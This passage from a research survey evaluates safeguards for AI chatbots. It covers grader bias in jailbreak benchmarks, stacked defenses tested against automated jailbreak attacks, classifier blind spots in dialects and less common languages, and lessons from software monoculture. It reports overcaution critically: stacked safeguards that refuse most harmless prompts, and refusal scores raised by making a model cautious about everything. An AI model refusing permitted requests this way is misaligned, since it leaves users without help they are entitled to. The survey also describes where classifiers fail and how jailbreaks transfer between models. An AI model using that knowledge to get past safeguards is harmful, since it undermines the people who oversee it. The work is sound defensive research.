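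| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% | 15% | 11% |

A defense that cut successful attacks by three-quarters, from 20% to 5%, would appear almost worthless when measured with the phrase search. Even when measured with GPT-4, the cut would appear to be less than half. These error rates may be higher than usual because a third of the examples were harmless but chosen to resemble harmful ones.

If a researcher knows a grader's error rates, the bias is easy to correct:

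true rate = (reported rate − false alarms) / (1 − false alarms − misses)

For the HarmBench classifier, a reported rate of 38.9% gives (0.389 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268 − 0.127), or 20%. But the classifier's error rates depend on the responses it grades. In Souly and colleagues' comparison, the same classifier had almost no bias, overrating responses by only 0.01. A correction based on one collection of responses can therefore make results on another less accurate.

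Graders can also draw on the same sources. Souly and colleagues trained a small grader for StrongREJECT on about 15,000 responses, 11,000 of them from HarmBench. Safety classifiers such as WildGuard are often used as graders too, and may share a bias described in *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages. The classifiers it tested were more likely to label a response harmful if the prompt was harmful, whatever the response contained. A grader with this bias could count a good refusal as a successful attack, and every study using it would underrate models that refuse well.

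### What 56 benchmarks measure

If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in roughly the same order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that couldn't rank the models reliably and compared the rankings from the other 48.

Benchmarks of the same general ability, such as reasoning or knowledge, mostly ranked models similarly. Rankings from safety benchmarks were much less similar. Their correlations were often weak, and sometimes close to zero or negative, among tests of refusal, bias and how well a model recognizes unsafe content. A developer could therefore choose a refusal test on which its model ranks well. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't make a test bad, because models can be good at refusing some kinds of request but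 not others.

Some tests seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John go to the gym together, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might fail because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. Yet BBQ was the only bias benchmark OpenAI reported for GPT-5, and the only one Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

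Desai and colleagues also compared tests of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal. How closely two tests' rankings matched was better predicted by whether both used an AI grader than by whether both were meant to measure the same thing. This may mostly reflect the difference between refusing requests and solving problems, rather than an effect of shared graders, because all the AI-graded tests were refusal tests and nearly all the others tested reasoning or comprehension. Replacing the default grader on four benchmarks with a model from another company also left the result unchanged.

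### Safety scores that follow general ability

In 2024 Ren and colleagues popularized the term "safetywashing" for presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety. According to Desai and colleagues' summary of this work, models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general ability. On such a benchmark, a developer can raise its safety score by making a more capable model, with no new safety work.

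Desai and colleagues found some support for this. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to tests of general ability than to tests of other kinds of safety. The average difference was only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it appeared among both older and newer models.

For privacy and unsafe behavior, however, more capable models tended to get worse safety scores. One of the unsafe-behavior tests, WMDP, measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons, so a model that learns more science will probably do worse on it unless its developer takes precautions. Developers can't use such tests for safetywashing, though the scores still partly measure ability.

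Refusal tests, the ones most relevant to safety classifiers and refusal training, were an exception to the pattern. Their rankings were less correlated with general ability, but models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on the two kinds of test were negatively correlated (−0.42). A developer can therefore raise a refusal score by making a model more cautious about everything, and a buyer who sees only that score can't tell whether the model has become better at recognizing harm.

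## Whether stacking different safeguards gives independent protection

Developers who stack safeguards count on them to fail on different requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that earlier work on language models had assumed this without measuring it for any pair of safeguards. They attacked seven safeguards one at a time and then together.

### Three questions about a stack

Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to write a phishing email. A filter rejects text that looks odd, and a safety classifier rejects requests that look harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions about a stack like this:

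- Can the same harmful request get past each safeguard when the attacker targets them separately? The attacker might beat the filter with one prompt and the classifier with a very different one. Phishing then counts as a weak spot for both, even if each safeguard would have blocked the prompt that beat the other.
- Do two safeguards fail on the same input? Now a single prompt asking for the email goes to both. A smoothly written prompt may pass the filter, but that doesn't help it past the classifier. The formula for joint failure applies to this question.
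- What still gets through when the attacker targets the whole stack? The attacker needs one prompt that passes the filter and the classifier and also persuades the chatbot to write the email.

An attacker may be able to beat each safeguard separately without finding one prompt that beats them all. The stack can also be weaker than separate tests suggest, because some safeguards alter the prompt.

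### Seven safeguards and two attacks

The experiment used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Alotaibi and Ahmed mainly tested Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot from 2023 with weak safety training, and repeated the tests on Meta's Llama-2-7B, which refuses much more often. They chose a weak chatbot as the main target because nobody can measure whether two safeguards fail together if the safeguards almost never fail.

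The researchers used an automated attack to make a separate prompt for each request and each safeguard, using full details of how that safeguard worked. They ran the attack three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard, and an AI grader judged the chatbot's answers. They then repeated the measurement with a second kind of automated attack. The two detectors of internal activity work at an early and a middle stage of the chatbot's processing.

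| Safeguard on Vicuna-7B | Success of the main attack | Success of the second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Check for unusual word fragments | 74% | 24% |
| Early-stage detector | 75% | 21% |
| Middle-stage detector | 73% | 21% |
| Safety classifier | 3% | 19% |
| Reminder to refuse | 75% | 7% |
| Vote among altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |

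The classifier provided nearly all the protection against the main attack. The vote helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference.

The second attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts as the main attack, so it usually succeeded less often. Against the classifier, however, it succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the main attack. The classifier flagged most of the main attack's prompts as jailbreaks but labeled many of the second attack's prompts harmless. It added very little protection against the second attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that about 81% of that attack's attempts failed against the classifier, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all.

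The reminder to refuse had the opposite result: it did not help against the main attack but cut the second attack's success rate from 22% to 7%. A developer who had tested only against the main attack would have kept the classifier and dropped the reminder. The improbable-text filter's performance also depended on the attack. It blocked all 100 prompts from an older attack but none of the 100 from the main one.

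These reversals support stacking safeguards, since a developer can't know which attack will come. But the results for the full stack all come from the main attack, so they don't show how much combining the classifier and the reminder would improve protection.

### Why the control matters

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked whether the safeguards had the same weaknesses by listing the requests that got past each one and correlating the lists. The 15 pairs that didn't include the classifier had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Taken alone, those figures would suggest that quite different safeguards share many weaknesses.

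As a control, the researchers ran the main attack three times on the chatbot with no safeguards and correlated the lists of successful requests in the same way. The average correlation between runs was 0.620, with individual pairs of runs ranging from 0.564 to 0.658. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, by at most 0.026. No pair of safeguards therefore had failures that were clearly more correlated than the results of two runs on the unprotected chatbot. The second attack led to the same conclusion.

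Much of the agreement arose because the chatbot answers some requests more readily than others, even without safeguards. If it readily writes phishing emails but seldom explains how to build a bomb, phishing will appear on most of the lists and bombs on few of them, regardless of the safeguards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded on the unprotected chatbot, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

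This doesn't mean the safeguards are independent. With two safeguards that each let through 74% of requests, about 55% of requests would get past both if their failures were independent, but about 66% would at a correlation of 0.585. A developer who multiplied the two failure rates would underestimate how many requests get past both, even if differences in difficulty between requests explained the whole error.

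The results don't show that the safeguards share a flaw, because the same level of agreement appeared without any safeguards. They don't rule one out either, because five of the six safeguards in these pairs had almost no effect on the main attack. Comparing two of them was therefore much like comparing two runs of the chatbot without safeguards. The uncertainty range for a typical pair was also 0.34 wide, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

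The classifier's correlations with the other safeguards were much lower, between 0.01 and 0.11. These low values don't show that the classifier has different blind spots. When failure rates are as far apart as 3% and 74%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.10 even if the blind spots overlap completely, and some of the measured values are close to that maximum.

Grading errors probably didn't determine the outcome. One of the researchers relabeled a sample of responses, including those the grader had scored inconsistently. With the new labels, the control fell to 0.594 and no pair exceeded it.

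On Llama-2, the main attack succeeded for only about 15 of the 100 requests, and the control varied between 0.17 and 0.50, which is too unstable for comparison. The method works best on weak systems, so it is less informative about the well-defended ones that most people use.

### The same prompts for every safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed also gave all seven safeguards the same 800 prompts from the main attack. The filter for improbable text and the early-stage detector had a correlation of 1.000, but only because neither blocked any prompts. Each also had a correlation of 1.000 with having no safeguard. The researchers had set the filters and detectors to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, and at that setting the filters and detectors rarely reacted to the attack. The classifier blocked 786 of the 800 prompts.

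The number of prompts a safeguard blocks can also be a misleading measure of how much protection it adds. On Llama-2, the middle-stage detector blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but attacks succeeded almost as often as before because nearly all of those prompts would have failed anyway. The check for unusual word fragments blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded.

### Attacking the whole stack

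The next table compares how often attacks on assembled stacks succeeded with two predictions. The first multiplies the safeguards' separate failure rates, which assumes that they fail independently. The second counts the requests that got past every safeguard when each was attacked separately, so it allows for safeguards failing on the same requests.

| Stack on Vicuna-7B | Predicted if independent | Predicted from overlap | Measured | Best single safeguard |
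|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the classifier | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| The two detectors | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Word-fragment check and vote | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The six weaker safeguards together stopped 43% of attacks, compared with 35% for the best of them alone. If they had failed independently, they would have stopped 86%. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone. On Llama-2, the full stack stopped all 300 attempts, but without the classifier, the other six did no better than the best of them alone.

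Even the prediction that allows for overlap was too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the safeguards, but random variation between runs may explain much of it. Two runs on the unprotected chatbot each succeeded for about 74% of requests. With a correlation of 0.62 between the runs, both would succeed for only about 67%. Using that overlap to predict a third run's success rate would therefore give an estimate about 7 points too low, even though there are no safeguards to interact. The two detectors show nearly the same gap, and neither blocked any of the main attack's prompts.

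Whatever causes safeguards to fail together, a developer who tests them separately and calculates their combined protection from the results will probably overestimate it. Testing the assembled stack avoids this problem.

### The cost in false refusals

Interactions between safeguards better explain the results for harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. The chatbot alone refused 8% of them. With each safeguard added separately, it refused 60% at least once, which was the predicted rate for the full stack. With the full stack, it refused 83%, including 23 prompts it had not refused with any single safeguard.

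If the safeguards had refused harmless prompts independently of one another, together they would have refused 81% of them. They tended to refuse the same prompts, which should have made the combined rate lower, but this advantage disappeared when they were combined. This is probably because the reminder and the vote both change what the chatbot reads, and it may refuse a prompt with both changes that it would answer with either one alone.

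The stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, taken from a benchmark for false refusals. Both sets contain prompts that are more likely than usual to trigger a refusal, so ordinary users would be refused less often. Compared with the classifier alone, the full stack reduced the main attack's successes only from nine to seven in 300 attempts, but raised false refusals on the first set from 26% to 83%.

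### Combining several safety classifiers

Safety classifiers only read text, so several can run side by side without altering one another's input. A developer can also combine their scores instead of letting any single classifier block a request, which can reduce both false alarms and misses.

In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built detectors that read the internal activity of four open language models, two Qwen and two Llama, and trained a small model to combine the detectors' verdicts. The best single detector had an average F1 score of 86.7 out of 100 on seven public tests, and the best combination scored 87.7. Only four of the 11 possible combinations beat the best single detector, so adding a weaker one often lowered the score. The gain is also probably slightly overstated, because it comes from the best of 11 results.

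Jiao and colleagues write that combinations of detectors from different families tended to do better, but their results for pairs don't show this. The four mixed pairs averaged 86.05, and the two single-family pairs averaged 86.4. All the detectors were trained on the same seven datasets, which may have limited what each could add to the others.

GuardNet, Neves and colleagues' detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, averages the scores of three small networks. The first rarely raises false alarms, the second misses few attacks, and the third sorts prompts into 15 classes. Together they had an F1 score of 0.92 on the developers' own test, compared with 0.87 for the first network alone and 0.81 for the second. That test has only 50 prompts, so a few verdicts could account for the difference. On JailbreakBench, the gain over the first network was about 0.04. Combining networks that err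 in opposite directions is sensible, but these tests are too small to show how much it helps.

### How often classifiers agree

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used three classifiers to judge five chatbots' answers to 346 harmful questions. Agreement between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. ShieldGemma agreed less with the other two, at 0.47 and 0.48. Each classifier was more sensitive than the others to some kinds of harm, so combining them could add some protection.

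Scores like these are only a rough guide to shared blind spots, partly because differences between the classifiers' policies lower them. The researchers counted an answer as unsafe if at least two classifiers flagged it. It is more worrying that this vote flagged fewer answers than the number that accurately gave the harmful information requested. Some of the accurate answers that went unflagged, which drew on Wikipedia, may have been mild enough to allow, but others were probably harmful and missed by two or three classifiers at once.

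Some kinds of request are hard for most classifiers. On *Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of safety tests unrelated to the PolyGuard classifier, classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.715 on hate speech but only 0.273 on identity misrepresentation. Wu and colleagues found that harmful prompts in disguised text were a common weak point among the 18 classifiers they tested, and most of the ten classifiers in Young's test misjudged the same 291 prompts. A second classifier offers little protection in these areas unless its developer has trained it for them.

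Attacks can also work against classifiers that were not used to create them. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) reports that prompts made with a Llama chatbot got past each of four classifiers, two from Meta and two from OpenAI, about 82% of the time on average. Even if no two classifiers caught the same prompt, catching 18% each would stop only 72% in total, so at least 28% must have passed all four. If the classifiers' failures were independent, 45% would have passed all four. These totals may include requests that the classifiers would have missed even if they were worded plainly.

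By contrast, *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that altered images that made one image-and-text classifier flag harmless requests worked on another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. The paper attributes this to the classifiers' different image encoders, the parts that turn pictures into numbers.

### Dialects and less common languages

Classifiers trained mostly on standard English can struggle with the same speakers but make opposite mistakes. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested three filters that screen text prompts for image generators. The study used an AI model to rewrite 4,616 prompts in five English dialects and compared the filters' verdicts on the original and rewritten prompts. The table shows the results for African American English.

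| Filter | Harmful prompts caught: standard English | Harmful prompts caught: dialect | Harmless prompts flagged: standard English | Harmless prompts flagged: dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 71.6% | 88.1% | 15.6% | 32.4% |
| LatentGuard | 37.3% | 52.4% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 30.0% | 26.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

NSFW-T and LatentGuard were more likely to flag requests written in African American English, while OpenAI's service missed more of the harmful ones. A developer could make up for those misses by adding NSFW-T, but the combined filters would then block about a third of harmless requests in the dialect. Random typing errors did not have the same effect, so the filters seem to react to the dialect itself and not just to unusual text.

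The cause appears to be training data, and a small change to that data may fix the problem. When Kim, Choi and Kim trained a filter only on standard English, its accuracy averaged 95% but fell to 68% for the group of prompts it handled worst. Replacing 1% of the training prompts with dialect versions raised the lowest accuracy for any group to more than 99%. But the same AI rewriting process produced both the training and test prompts, and prompts from real speakers may be harder to classify.

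Adding a second English-trained classifier might also leave gaps in other languages. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the largest ShieldGemma model flagged 6% of prompts asking for misinformation in English, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. The model missed most of the English prompts too, so language explains only part of the problem. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) reports that classifier performance varies widely across six varieties of Arabic and is particularly weak in the Maghrebi varieties of North Africa.

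Specialized classifiers could be a better addition to a stack for these users. The small classifiers in *AfriGuard* (2026), trained for African languages, performed about as well as ShieldGemma and other large models while using much less computing power.

Chatbots' own refusals vary less regularly across languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages and found that 22 were easier to misuse in English than in languages with little training data. Poor language skills may explain some of this apparent safety. In *AfriGuard*'s tests, chatbots often failed to help with harmful requests in African languages because their answers were garbled or incomplete. A grader that looks only for harmful help would count those answers as safe.

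## What the software monoculture debate found

Computer security experts had much the same argument about operating systems in the 2000s. Researchers have since counted how many security flaws different operating systems share, but little comparable evidence exists for safety classifiers.

### The case against a single operating system

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Microsoft Windows endangered society. Power grids, banks and emergency services depend on networked computers. A government can concentrate its defenses on a few essential machines, such as those that control air traffic, but not on millions of home and office computers whose owners know little about security. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread mainly among those ordinary computers. Someone writing a worm would normally have to guess what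 software the next machine runs. But Windows made up 94% of the relevant software sold to US consumers in 2002, so a guess of Windows was nearly always right.

Spare computers protect an organization against random breakdowns, but not against a worm that can infect the spares too. Geer and colleagues concluded that only a mix of different systems could contain such an attack. They did not expect the market to produce such a mix, because people who needed Microsoft Office to exchange files had to stay with Windows.

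They mainly proposed a rule that no operating system could run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the technical details that competitors needed to make compatible products, and suggested barring it from releasing Office for Windows until equally good versions for Linux and Mac were ready. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, since that would create two monopolies.

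The report was controversial. Its publisher, a trade association, had campaigned against Microsoft during the US antitrust case. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report appeared but still held the same view three years later.

One of the report's estimates looks doubtful. Geer and colleagues reasoned that Windows had four to six times as much code as its competitors, that flaws grow with the square of the amount of code, and that Windows should therefore have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. A later count found 495 flaws in Windows 2000 and 444 in Red Hat, a version of Linux. Such counts depend on how hard people look, but the gap is far smaller than they predicted. The report's main argument still holds, because it depends on Windows being common rather than on it being worse than the alternatives.

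### The cost of running several systems

RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003), an early reply from an industry analyst firm, argued that a company with two operating systems has to watch for flaws in both. This is a real burden, since Geer and colleagues had themselves counted 39 mandatory Windows patches by mid-September 2003, about one every six days. Many users couldn't keep up, and the Slammer worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier.

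Bradner (2004) accepted that with ten unrelated systems, only about a tenth of an organization's machines would be at risk from any one attack, but doubted that a buyer could find more than three. A column in Communications of the ACM questioned whether a mix of systems would help. Two water pumps from different makers protect a plant if either can do the job alone, but computers often can't replace one another. When a Canadian tax system failed, nobody could file a return, and running different software in Ireland's tax system would have made no difference. The column also noted that programmers tend to overlook the same cases, as Knight and Leveson had found in their experiment.

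Even one of the 2003 report's co-authors came to doubt its reasoning. In December 2010, Bruce Schneier, in *Software Monoculture*, made three criticisms:

- Computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and settings. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.
- Diversity costs money and expertise. Experts can make one system more secure than less skilled staff can make two.
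- Two or three systems provide little diversity, and a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts.

Schneier still called monoculture dangerous, but thought that protecting existing systems was more important than varying them.

Whether the third criticism is right depends on whether the attacker needs to reach one machine or all of them. Suppose each of two operating systems has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can currently exploit. If a company uses only one system, the attacker has a 10% chance of reaching every machine. If it uses both, the chance of getting in somewhere rises to 19%, but the chance of reaching every machine falls to 1%. Using both is better for a company that could survive losing half its computers, and worse for one that a single break-in would ruin.

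In *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, Rosenzweig (2021) considers the risk of software monoculture manageable for most systems but not for government systems, where it threatens national security.

### Attacks that identical computers help to stop

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University made a more detailed case for uniform software. In 2007, when the US Air Force was planning to run nearly identical programs on all its new desktop computers, they held a workshop on the risks. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks into three classes.

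| Attack | What the attacker exploits | Effect of making computers identical |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up a computer | Helps, because experts can prepare one setup carefully |
| Technology | Errors in the software itself | Hurts, because one attack works on every machine |
| Trust | The trust that machines on a network place in one another | Helps, because a mixed network gives the attacker more kinds of weakness to choose from |

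The workshop's participants believed configuration mistakes were the most common weakness, but they had no data to confirm this. If they were right, a uniform system would stop most current attacks. Attackers would then turn to errors in the software, where uniformity is a disadvantage. Birman and Schneider therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead with identical desktops but add automated diversity, which makes copies of a program differ in ways users never notice. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) repeats this recommendation.

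The best-known kind of automated diversity randomizes memory layout. A program works the same wherever the computer stores its parts in memory, but many attacks depend on knowing where those parts are. Microsoft's Windows Vista chooses the locations at random, so an attack that works on one computer may fail on the next. This costs much less than maintaining two operating systems, because staff have only one to learn and patch.

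Under randomization, an attacker who guesses the wrong location usually crashes the program, which is a serious failure if the program has to keep running. Randomization also works only while the locations stay secret, and *N-Variant Systems* cites successful remote attacks on it and on similar methods.

Identical programs can also help protect one another. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposes that copies of a program monitor for attacks together, so that when one detects an attack, it can alert the others. This sharing can also spread mistakes, as it did when antivirus firms copied one another's detections.

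### Counting shared flaws

The protection gained from using a mix of systems depends on how many flaws they share. In *Analysis of Operating System Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) counted the flaws shared among 11 operating systems, using 2,270 flaws that a US government database recorded between 1994 and 2011. The last column of the table counts only flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network on servers without extra applications.

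| Pair of systems | Flaws in each | Shared, full installation | Shared, stripped-down server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 560 and 334 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD (both BSD) | 153 and 279 | 57 | 33 |
| Solaris and Windows 2000 | 426 and 495 | 10 | 3 |
| Red Hat and Windows 2003 | 444 and 560 | 2 | 1 |
| Debian and Windows 2008 | 213 and 334 | 0 | 0 |

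Unrelated operating systems had almost no flaws in common, while 84% of the flaws in Windows 2008 were also in Windows 2003. On stripped-down servers, only seven flaws affected four or more systems. The most widespread was in how three versions of Windows and three of BSD handled TCP, a standard for exchanging data over the internet.

Past records of shared flaws were also a good guide to future ones. Garcia and colleagues used data up to 2009 to choose four systems with few flaws in common: OpenBSD, Solaris, Debian and Windows 2003. Over the next two years, only two flaws affected more than one of these systems in full installations, and each affected just two.

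These counts may miss some shared flaws, because the database doesn't show whether anyone checked a flaw against every system, and researchers look less closely at unpopular systems. The counts may also overstate the risk from shared flaws, because two systems with the same flaw may each need a different attack.

The counts also depend on what researchers treat as one product. *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures* (Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues, 2019) studied six server operating systems from 2012 to 2017. Ubuntu and Novell, two versions of Linux, shared 330 flaws, about 80% of Novell's total. Of these, 301 were in the Linux kernel, the core that both use. Because the database lists the kernel as a separate product, Gorbenko and colleagues suspect that the earlier study by Garcia and colleagues missed such flaws.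 That may be why the earlier study found only 15 flaws common to Debian and Ubuntu. In the 2019 study, however, Windows shared no flaws with the other five systems.

Gorbenko and colleagues also tested Schneier's point about mixed networks. They considered a service that sends each request to three versions of Linux and compares the answers. The service stops only if all three versions fail, gives a wrong answer if two of them do, and leaks data if any one of them does. The table shows how many flaws an attacker could use over a network to cause each kind of harm.

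| Systems running the service | Stop the service | Corrupt its answers | Leak its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novell alone | 145 | 91 | 99 |
| Red Hat alone | 354 | 267 | 275 |
| Ubuntu alone | 496 | 335 | 336 |
| All three | 24 | 99 | 577 |

Compared with Novell alone, the mix of Novell and two weaker systems had a sixth as many flaws that could stop the service, but nearly six times as many that could leak its data. The mix was also slightly worse at preventing wrong answers.

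### When the shared part was a security product

Early on July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Windows computers running Falcon, its product for detecting attacks. The update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). Computers crashed and kept restarting, which disrupted hospitals and airlines. Microsoft put the number affected at about 8.5 million, under 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's report *CrowdStrike*.

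The cause was a mismatch between a new type of detection rule, which CrowdStrike had introduced in February 2024 with 21 input fields, and Falcon's code, which supplied only 20. Testing missed the problem partly because the first rules accepted anything in the last field, according to Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update*. The July update was the first to check that field, which made Falcon try to read a value that didn't exist and crashed Windows.

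By July 29, the number of Windows machines online was back to about 99% of its usual level, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the inputs it has, and extended the fix to older versions. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), it also hired two outside security firms to review its code and its process for releasing updates. SC Media UK reports that CrowdStrike says this failure is "now incapable of recurring".

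The case supports part of Geer and colleagues' argument. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that Linux and Mac computers didn't use the faulty file and kept working, so an organization with a mix of systems would have lost only some of its machines. But a limit on market share would not have identified Falcon as a danger, because only a small fraction of all computers crashed. The damage was severe because of who owned those computers. Their number was about the same as the highest estimate for the Storm worm, which Schneier had used to show that monoculture was less dangerous than it seemed.

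A shared safety classifier could fail in a similar way. If a company hosts one for many customers, a faulty update could make all the customers' chatbots refuse harmless requests at once. Services that run their own downloaded copies would be less likely to fail at the same time.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

A software attack usually works only on systems that run the same code. Red Hat and Windows 2003, for example, shared two flaws out of about a thousand. By contrast, more than half of the reliable jailbreaks in Chang and colleagues' experiment carried over between small language models that shared only their safety training. The first figure counts flaws and the second counts successful attacks, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that switching to an unrelated AI model gives much less protection than switching to an unrelated operating system.

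A flaw in a classifier is harder to repair exactly than a flaw in ordinary software. CrowdStrike could find the missing input and add a check, but a classifier has no faulty line of code to correct. Its developer can retrain it on requests it missed, but the new version may still miss rewordings of them or start blocking harmless requests. When Amazon updated its text system, the new version introduced as many shared errors as it corrected. Some blind spots are easier to repair. Kim, Choi and Kim nearly eliminated a filter's dialect errors with a small change to its training data.

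Software repairs are exact but often slow. Gorbenko and colleagues estimate that in 2017 the average time to repair a flaw after it was disclosed ranged from 34 days for Ubuntu to 225 days for MacOS. Geer and colleagues warned that patches to very complex software regularly create new flaws.

Randomizing a program's memory layout stops attacks that depend on details irrelevant to what the program does, but jailbreaks work through the meaning and wording of a request, which a model has to process to be useful. The nearest equivalent is to train the same model again with different random choices. Chang and colleagues found that most of their reliable jailbreaks still transferred between models that differed only in this way. Randomization also relies on secrecy, which an open classifier lacks because anyone can inspect it.

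A computer worm spreads from one machine to the next without help, but someone has to send a jailbreak to each chatbot. This makes it less likely that many chatbots will suddenly fail at once, although people can publish jailbreaks for others to use. AI agents that read one another's messages are more like computers exposed to a worm, because one agent could pass a hostile instruction to the next.

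Replacing a safety classifier is much easier than replacing an operating system, and developers can choose from more than a dozen open classifiers. Lock-in and a shortage of alternatives are therefore weaker objections to diversity in AI than in operating systems. But many of these classifiers share prompts, labels or base models, much as Ubuntu and Novell share the Linux kernel.

Birman and Schneider's argument for shared configurations tested by experts applies well to small AI companies. A developer may turn off a classifier's output check by mistake or write a policy that leaves out a serious harm. A shared setup would prevent many such mistakes, but attackers would then have more reason to look for blind spots in the classifier itself.

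**Flaws in a common standard.** Birman and Schneider warned that varying the code can't stop an attack that exploits what a standard allows. The same problem arises when many developers adopt one incomplete list of harms, even if their classifiers share no models or training data.

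## What happened when antivirus firms copied each other's detections

Separately built products can share a mistake if one firm copies it from another. Around 2010, several antivirus companies showed that this was happening in their industry. When one scanner wrongly flagged a harmless file, many other firms' scanners could soon flag it too.

### Why firms relied on their rivals' verdicts

VirusTotal, a website that opened in 2004 and now belongs to Google, runs antivirus scanners from dozens of companies on any file a user submits and lists each scanner's verdict. VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) describes the original arrangement, in which users got many opinions on a suspicious file and antivirus companies got new malware to study. When a scanner seemed to have missed something, VirusTotal sent the file to the company that made the scanner.

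Antivirus companies received far more files than they could study. Each got tens of thousands a day in 2010, and by 2016 VirusTotal alone was getting about 400,000 a day. If ten rivals had already identified a file as a certain kind of malware, an analyst knew where to start. But a company could also add the detection to its own product without any analysis.

Product tests rewarded companies for copying each other's detections. Magnus Kalkuhl, an analyst at the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky Lab, explained in 2010 that some tests used hundreds of thousands of files, too many for the testers to check. The testers often treated a file as malicious if several scanners flagged it. A product that correctly ignored a clean file could therefore lose points for missing malware, and its maker could regain them by copying the other scanners' mistake.

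### Three tests with clean files

In 2009, a German computer magazine tested whether false detections spread. It created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to flag it as malicious and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file, according to Kalkuhl's *On the way to better testing*, published on Kaspersky's Securelist website.

Kaspersky then ran a larger version and presented it to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 clean files, falsely flagged ten of them and uploaded all 20 again over the next few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files.

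The ten files that Kaspersky left unflagged could have served as a control, because a firm that flagged one of them could not have been copying Kaspersky. Kalkuhl gives no results for them. He accepts that some of the false alarms probably came from aggressive heuristics (general rules that flag anything that looks odd), but without those results we can't tell how many.

Later reports confused the two experiments. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, says the magazine created ten files, while a Reuters investigation from the same year gives Kaspersky's total as ten instead of 20.

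KrebsOnSecurity also reports a test by Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor. Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were clean, but seven products flagged them.

| | Magazine | Kaspersky | Dr.Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean files | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| First to flag them | Kaspersky, at the magazine's request | Kaspersky, for ten of the files | Seven products, by mistake |
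| Later result | More than 20 scanners after some months | Up to 14 other firms after ten days | Half of all products after a week |

Dr.Web never flagged the files itself, so its test suggests that false alarms can spread without anyone deliberately creating the first one. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from an interview with Dr.Web's chief executive, Boris Sharov, and some of the later products may have made the same mistake independently.

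### A harmless file with a virus's name

An accident from the same year is better evidence of copying, because scanners repeated the same wrong name. In March 2010 Panda Security, another antivirus firm, published a harmless file that it deliberately flagged so customers could check their connection to its online scanner. On March 20 Kaspersky mistakenly flagged the file as Bredolab, an unrelated program that gives attackers hidden access to a computer. Other scanners soon gave the file the same name.

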